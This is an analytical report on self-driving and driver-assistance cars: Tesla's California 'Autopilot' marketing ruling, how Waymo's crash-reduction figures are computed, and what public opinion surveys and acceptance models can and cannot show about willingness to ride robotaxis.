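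A car's display can correct the impression given by a misleading system name only if drivers understand the display. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes and said what its assistance systems were doing. Almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had detected a car ahead or adjusted its speed. Most struggled to tell when it had not detected a vehicle that was still out of range, and a short lesson on the display's icons did not solve this problem. The lesson did help people notice that lane centring had stopped working, though they often couldn't say why it had stopped.

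### The California ruling on Tesla

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that cars with these features could not drive themselves then and still cannot. The department, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found that both terms were misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the finding that Tesla's naming follows "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberate ambiguity that misleads consumers.

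The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026), so it kept both licences.

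Tesla argued in its defence that the department had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. It has also sued to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). According to EVMagz, Tesla argues in its complaint, dated 13 February, that regulators failed to prove that consumers thought the cars could operate without human supervision.

How long the department had known about the names is relevant to whether it treated Tesla fairly, but not to what buyers believed. Tesla's argument about proof is harder to answer, because the IIHS survey does not show that most people who buy a Tesla believe the car drives itself. The survey shows that the name "Autopilot" leads more people to think they can take their hands off the wheel or read a book, but buyers also see Tesla's instructions, and the manual calls the steering function a "hands-on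 feature".

A separate case brought by Tesla customers in California ran into a similar difficulty. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a class over the company's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because nothing proved that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, which is a separate question from whether the statement was true.

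### Waymo's published crash record

Waymo publishes how many crashes its driverless taxis have had, by severity and by city, and compares them with an estimate for human drivers. These figures describe the crash risk passengers face, because nobody in the car is supposed to catch its mistakes. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's, the crash record also reflects the driver, who may catch the system's mistakes.

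To make the comparison, Waymo multiplies the distance it has driven by the crash rate of human drivers in the areas it serves, which gives the number of crashes to expect if people had driven those miles. It then subtracts its own crashes. Its September 2026 total of 841 fewer injury crashes, an 82 per cent reduction, implies about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo. For serious injuries, the figures to March 2026 imply about 50 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. With only three crashes, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent, even if the human estimate is exactly right.

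Comparisons of this kind can err in either direction. They understate Waymo's advantage unless researchers correct for unreported human crashes. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers overstates Waymo's advantage over a careful driver, but it is a sensible benchmark for a city, because those drivers are part of the traffic that Waymo's cars would replace.

Empty cars are a more difficult problem, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger counted had nobody on board. If the crashes of empty cars injured nobody, but would have injured people as often as the others with someone on board, Waymo's count would rise from 185 injury crashes to about 370. That is still 64 per cent below the human estimate. This doubling is close to the largest correction that empty cars could justify, since some of their crashes must have injured people outside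 the car.

The estimated human rate would have to be about five and a half times too high to erase the difference in injury crashes. The objections therefore give good reason to doubt the exact percentage, but much less reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver where they operate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found a smaller reduction of 68 per cent, but their figure covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, so the gap alone is not evidence that Waymo exaggerates.

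Waymo passengers cannot check any of this from their own rides. Even with average human drivers, someone who travelled 1,000 miles a year would have only about a 1 in 250 chance each year of being in a crash that serious. More than 99 in 100 passengers would avoid such a crash in a year with either Waymo or human drivers, so they could learn almost nothing from their own rides about which was safer. To find out, they have to rely on the published record or on somebody who has read it.

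### Why observation cannot isolate the effect of information

Because owners choose their products, brands can differ in how owners treat their cars even if the products, names and advertisements are identical. Suppose that 60 per cent of adventurous drivers and 20 per cent of cautious ones would treat any assistance system as self-driving. If adventurous drivers make up 80 per cent of one brand's buyers and 10 per cent of another's, and the rest are cautious, then 52 per cent of the first brand's owners and 24 per cent of the second's will treat their cars as self-driving.

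In the IIHS survey of regular users, most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about evenly split between men and women. The three groups also differed in age. The survey left out owners who had tried a system and given it up. Those who stopped after a fright are probably the least comfortable with automation, so the survey probably overstates how comfortable buyers are.

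The effects of different sources of information are also hard to separate. A Tesla owner may not remember whether a particular belief came from the system's name, the website, the manual, the warnings in the car or her own drives. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, writes that researchers have paid little attention to how information given in advance affects drivers' mental models, although this information seems to matter a great deal.

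Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California in early 2026 after a state ruling. Researchers could get a better test of whether the name misled buyers by comparing people who bought the same model before and after the change. If it did, the later buyers should expect less of the system. The comparison would be imperfect, because news of the case reached buyers at about the same time as the new wording.

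## Surveys on safety information and willingness to use

Waymo's passengers cannot judge from their own rides how safe its driverless taxis are, so they have to rely on information such as the company's crash record. Most of the evidence on whether safety information makes people willing to ride comes from surveys of what people say they would do, and pollsters seldom check whether they did it.

### How many people would ride

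Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Only 5 per cent had ever ridden in a driverless car, and 71 per cent said they would be not too or not at all comfortable doing so. Another 16 per cent said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 per cent said extremely or very comfortable.

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a similar result from a larger survey of 8,567 American adults, conducted in February and March. About a quarter said they would be somewhat or very comfortable riding alone. Lack of awareness explains little of the reluctance, since 81 per cent already knew that companies offer self-driving taxi rides.

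Opinions vary less between countries than within them. Britons were the most wary in YouGov's November 2026 survey, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy. Singapore was the exception, with 43 per cent positive, according to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026). *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used 2024 data from 29 countries, where 57 per cent of people were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Across the three uses of AI it examined, more than 93 per cent of the variation in attitudes was within countries.

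The wording of the question matters too. When Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries whether they would feel safe in a self-driving car, 36 per cent said safe and 36 per cent unsafe.

People may also become more willing to use a product while thinking less of it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (October 2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during the year while more of them considered using it. Similarly, The Harris Poll UK's *We’ll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* describes British people as more willing to try driverless taxis than comfortable with them. A robotaxi company does not need majority approval to find passengers. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports that Waymo was providing nearly half a million paid rides a week in January.

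### A poll that took safety for granted

The Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, which City & State's *Poll* (2026) describes as a market research project of the firm Slingshot Strategies, surveyed 2,081 American consumers about robotaxis in late March 2026. Hawkins (2026) reports the results in *Most people still don't want anything to do with robotaxis*. When asked whether they would ride in one, 53 per cent said no and 26 per cent said they were not currently considering it. To take safety out of the question, the pollsters then told people to assume that the technology was "100 percent safe". Even so, 42 per cent said they would never consider using a robotaxi, and another 22 per cent were not currently considering it.

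The pollsters also offered a choice between this perfectly safe robotaxi and a taxi with a human driver.

| Offer | Robotaxi | Human driver | Neither, or no taxis at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi "100 percent safe" | 12% | 56% | About a third |
| The same, and $5 cheaper | 19% | 48% | About a third |

The share of people who neither ruled out a robotaxi ride nor put off the idea rose from 21 to 36 per cent after assurances about safety and lower prices. Hawkins is therefore a little too gloomy in concluding that such assurances hardly change the results. However, some of the 15-point rise may come from the change of wording, because it's easier to "consider" a robotaxi than to say one would ride in it. The same people also answered both questions, a weakness the poll shares with the Swiss survey of AI labels.

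The remaining 42 per cent may not have believed the premise, may have wanted something from a taxi besides safety, or may never take taxis. Each explanation predicts different answers elsewhere.

### Whether people believe the car is safe

No test could show that a car is "100 per cent safe", so a sceptical respondent has good reason to treat the phrase as advertising. Most people also start out believing that driverless cars are unsafe. In May 2026, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 Americans which car was currently safer to meet at a pedestrian crossing. A car driven by the average person was chosen by 61 per cent and a driverless car by 11 per cent, while the rest saw no difference or were unsure. Auto Service World's *Consumers cool on autonomous vehicles* describes another Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report survey, in which more than half the respondents called autonomous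 taxis dangerous and only 5 per cent called them safe.

These beliefs may be becoming more common. In a 2025 round of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* polling, 34 per cent of Americans thought that widespread use of driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries on the road. That share was 42 per cent in a later round that year, in which 64 per cent also said they would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, compared with 14 per cent in a car driven by a person.

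Someone with these views cannot drop them because a pollster asks her to. She may read "100 percent safe" as "the company calls it safe" and answer on that basis. If so, her refusal is weak evidence of how she would treat a car she believed was safe. The pollsters could have checked by asking people afterwards how safe they had imagined the car to be, but Hawkins reports no such question.

Disbelief does not fully explain people's reluctance, though. Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, cites research by Tennant and colleagues in which most drivers agreed that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers but still felt uncomfortable about riding in one or driving beside one. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, from November 2026, found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they will one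 day be as safe as human-driven ones. This is weaker evidence, because someone who expects the cars to become safe later can reasonably avoid them now.

### What else people want from a driver

In the March poll, 32 per cent said they would prefer a human at the wheel even if robotaxis were safe and cheaper, and one in three said no amount of money would get them to ride in one. Other surveys suggest why people want a human present. Molla reports that when the same pollster surveyed 8,000 American voters in May 2025, their biggest worries were the lack of human judgement and having nobody there if something went wrong. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board.

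Some of these wishes are about more than avoiding crashes. A car that never hits anything could still break down in a tunnel or leave a passenger alone when she falls ill. Some people in a British survey by the comparison site Go.Compare feared being trapped inside if the systems failed, according to GB News' *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* (2026). In June 2026 polling of Londoners published by the London Datastore, the main concern was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies (48 per cent), ahead of road danger (41 per cent).

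Human drivers can also endanger passengers. Kothari reports that 56 per cent of women living where Waymo operates were more worried about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by human drivers, so up to 44 per cent were at least as worried about the drivers. Where Waymo did not operate, at most 31 per cent were. Crash rates also omit the risk of harassment and assault, and in this case the omission understates the benefit of robotaxis.

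Other objections are unrelated to passenger safety. Nearly a third of people in the Go.Compare survey said they would avoid robotaxis because they oppose replacing human drivers with machines. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons' greatest fear about self-driving cars is job losses. Someone who avoids robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs could still refuse to ride in one even if they fully believed Waymo's safety report.

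### People who do not take taxis

On every measure in the March poll, a third or more of consumers said they didn't use taxis, ride-hailing or robotaxis and had no plans to. Many of them presumably also said they would never consider a robotaxi. If all of them did, they would make up about three-quarters of the 42 per cent who gave that answer. Their answer is not evidence of what they think about automation, because someone who drives everywhere might be equally firm about never taking a minicab.

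People who do not take taxis cannot explain the preference for a human driver, because they chose neither taxi. Among those who picked one of the two, 82 per cent chose the human driver, and 72 per cent still did when the robotaxi was $5 cheaper. The first figure is close to the result of a British YouGov poll of 1,000 adults, in which 85 per cent said they would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. That poll gave no assurance that the driverless taxi was safe. The polls differ in country and wording, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the words "100 percent safe" had very little effect on people's choices.

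The March poll cannot separate the two remaining explanations, disbelief in the safety figures and the wish for a human on board, but an experiment could. Researchers would tell random groups of regular taxi users different things about a robotaxi's crash rate, ask how safe they now believe it to be, and then offer it with or without an attendant. If people accepted the figures but chose the robotaxi only when it carried an attendant, more crash data would be unlikely to persuade them to ride without one. Better evidence or a more credible source might help if they did not accept the figures.

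### How safe is safe enough

Even people who accept that a driverless car is safer than average may want it to be safer still. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) concluded in *How safe is safe enough?* that two biases contribute to consumers' demand for extreme safety from self-driving cars. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average seems to them less safe than their own driving. People also tend to be warier of an algorithm than of a person doing the same job, a bias known as algorithm aversion. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Wong cites, people lost trust in an algorithm much more quickly than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

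Wanting more than average safety is not always a bias, however. Suppose one driver in ten causes half of all crashes. The other nine-tenths then have a crash rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56 per cent of the average, so a car would have to be about 44 per cent safer than average to match them. Most drivers can therefore have a crash rate below the mean, though not below the median.

Overconfidence could explain why people reject a car that is slightly safer than average, but it is a poor explanation for rejecting one with Waymo's record. If the average crash rate is 1, a driver who believes she is twice as safe as average will put her own rate at 0.5. A car that is 20 per cent safer than average has a rate of 0.8, so she will conclude that it would raise her risk by 60 per cent. A car that is 82 per cent safer, which is Waymo's figure for injury crashes, has a rate of 0.18, so she should prefer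 it. To reject it on safety grounds, she would have to think herself more than five and a half times as safe as the average driver. Overconfidence also fits taxis badly, because a taxi passenger is choosing between the robotaxi and a stranger's driving. Algorithm aversion, or not knowing or believing the record, would explain the refusal better.

### News of a crash

Most people hear about the safety of autonomous vehicles through news reports, usually after something has gone wrong. Wong tested how the content of such a report affects perceived safety. She had 600 drivers, 400 in the UK and 200 in Hong Kong, read about a fictional crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. One version described the victim and gave a detailed account of the crash. The other described the car's advanced equipment and gave invented figures for how far accidents and deaths had fallen since autonomous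 vehicles came into use. The drivers then answered five questions about how safe they thought autonomous vehicles were.

Readers of the first version thought the vehicles less safe than readers of the second did. Wong had predicted this from the idea that a personal, specific story sets off an emotional response, while impersonal facts prompt more deliberate reasoning. The result does not confirm this explanation, because the versions also differed in how favourable they were, and unfavourable statistics might have worried people as much as the victim's story did. The study also had no comparison group that read no news, or only a bare report of the crash, so it's unclear whether the figures reassured people or the story alarmed them.

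The experiment shows that what people read about a crash can change perceived safety, at least for a few minutes after they read it. It did not measure whether anyone became more willing to ride. The result might still encourage carmakers who want to answer bad news with statistics, but Wong's figures were hypothetical and were not attributed to a source that readers might distrust.

The March poll came closer to testing the effect of a real safety record. The pollsters showed people data comparing crashes by Tesla's robotaxis with crashes by Waymo's. Afterwards, 87 per cent said they were concerned about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis, and 69 per cent said the data made them less likely to consider riding in one. Although these numbers look far larger than the effect of assuming perfect safety, they don't necessarily show that bad news persuades people more than good news does.

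The two questions are not comparable, though. Earlier in the poll, 79 per cent of people had said they would not ride in a robotaxi or were not considering it. The other 21 per cent could account for at most 21 of the 69 points, so at least 48 came from people who had no plans to ride in any robotaxi. These people could sincerely say that the crash data made them less likely to ride, but Tesla lost no passengers among them. To find out how many customers such a comparison drives away, or how many a good record attracts, researchers would have to show the data to a random half of a group of people who already take taxis and count how many in each half order a robotaxi.

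### What acceptance models can establish

Many researchers approach the same question through acceptance models, which link people's beliefs about a technology to their intention to use it. The best known is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s to explain why office workers adopted or rejected new software. In this model, people who find a system useful and easy to use intend to use it, and most then do. Researchers who study automated vehicles have added trust and perceived safety to the model.

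They usually fit these models with structural equation modelling. They ask several questions about each concept, treat the answers as imperfect signs of an underlying score, and then estimate how strongly the scores are connected. A simple version for perceived safety (*S*), trust (*T*) and intention (*I*) is

*T* = *aS* + error

*I* = *bT* + *cS* + error

Here *a* is the effect of perceived safety on trust, *b* is the effect of trust on intention, and *c* is any effect of perceived safety on intention that does not pass through trust. If the equations describe causal relationships, raising perceived safety by one unit raises intention by *ab* + *c*.

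The survey answers cannot show that perceived safety increases trust and that trust then increases intention to use. Suppose *c* is zero, perceived safety and trust have a correlation of 0.6, and trust and intention have a correlation of 0.5. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 between perceived safety and intention. The reverse order, in which intention increases trust and trust increases perceived safety, also predicts 0.3. For example, a student who has decided to take robotaxis because they are cheap may come to trust them, and then judge them safe to feel at ease with her decision. A third explanation, in which a person's general trust in machines affects both her safety rating and her intention, predicts 0.3 as well. The model can therefore fit the data perfectly whichever explanation is true, but a convincing safety report would produce more passengers only under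 the first. Among the robo-adviser customers in the vignette experiment, for instance, self-rated understanding correlated with trust, but the proof that raised understanding did not raise trust.

For *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed people in Wuhan, China, where the technology company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. They found that cost sensitivity and behavioural intention were the strongest positive predictors of adoption, while trust and support for government policy, which they measured together, played a less clear role. Baidu's fares were roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares, so price may have mattered more than reassurance.

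Cai and Wang's measure of adoption is still an imagined choice. Each of the 336 people in the analysis ranked four ways of travelling in ten realistic scenarios, and Cai and Wang counted how often each person chose the robotaxi. It is unsurprising that people who intended to use robotaxis also chose them in these scenarios. The example scenario they print lists the time, fare, number of transfers and punctuality of each option, but nothing about safety. Only 60 per cent of the respondents had ever ridden in one of the robotaxis. Cai and Wang also recruited about half their respondents, before screening, at the service's own pick-up and drop-off points, where keen users are easiest to find.

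### Whether riding changes minds

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them. In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found 72 per cent against 21 per cent, but they also counted people who were "somewhat" comfortable. They call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, ahead of every demographic characteristic.

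This is correct as a prediction, but self-selection weakens it as a claim about how a ride affects people, because people chose whether to ride and nervous people stayed away. Those who have ridden differ from the rest in every way that Batur and Pendyala report.

| More likely to have ridden | Less likely to have ridden |
|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 44: 12.8% | Aged 65 or over: 1.1% |
| Graduate degree: 18.1% | Some college or associate degree: 3.1% |
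| Highest household income: 12.6% | Lowest household income: 3.4% |
| Men: 10.2% | Women: 4.1% |

Men and younger, richer and better-educated people were also more comfortable with the cars in general, so some of the gap between riders and others would exist even if riding had changed no one's mind.

Self-selection could in principle account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Out of 1,000 adults, 70 have ridden, and 72 per cent of them, or about 50, are comfortable. Of the 930 who have not ridden, 21 per cent, or about 195, are comfortable. If riding changed nobody's opinion, those 245 people were comfortable all along, and about 20 per cent of them took a ride, compared with 20 of the other 755, or 2.6 per cent. Comfortable people would then have been about eight times as likely to ride as everyone else. That is a large difference, but people with graduate degrees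 were six times as likely to ride as people with some college education, and comfort is a more direct reason to ride than a degree. The survey is therefore compatible with a ride having no effect, a large effect or anything in between.

Comparing cities avoids part of the problem, since residents do not choose whether Waymo operates where they live. Kothari reports that in a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 Americans by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 52 per cent of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 per cent elsewhere. Among parents, 30 per cent in those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. Kothari calls this a case of seeing is believing. But Waymo chooses its cities, and it has reason to start where residents and authorities are already receptive. San Francisco may have been more open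 to robotaxis than most of the country before they arrived. Surveys of the same cities before and after Waymo's launch, alongside similar cities it had not yet entered, would be more convincing.

About three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take manual control of an automated car if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders want this just as much as people who have never ridden in one. This suggests that even if riding affects people's comfort, it doesn't make them trust the car with everything.

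The cleanest test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare the two halves a few months later, including how many people in each had paid for a ride. Cai and Wang describe a field test in South Korea in which people who had a better experience of an autonomous taxi reported more trust and a stronger intention to use it. This finding has the same weakness as the other correlations, because people who are already enthusiastic are likely to enjoy the ride more.

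Any comfort people gained from free rides would come mostly from learning how the car brakes, whether it hesitates at junctions and what it is like to sit behind an empty driver's seat, rather than from evidence that the car is safe.
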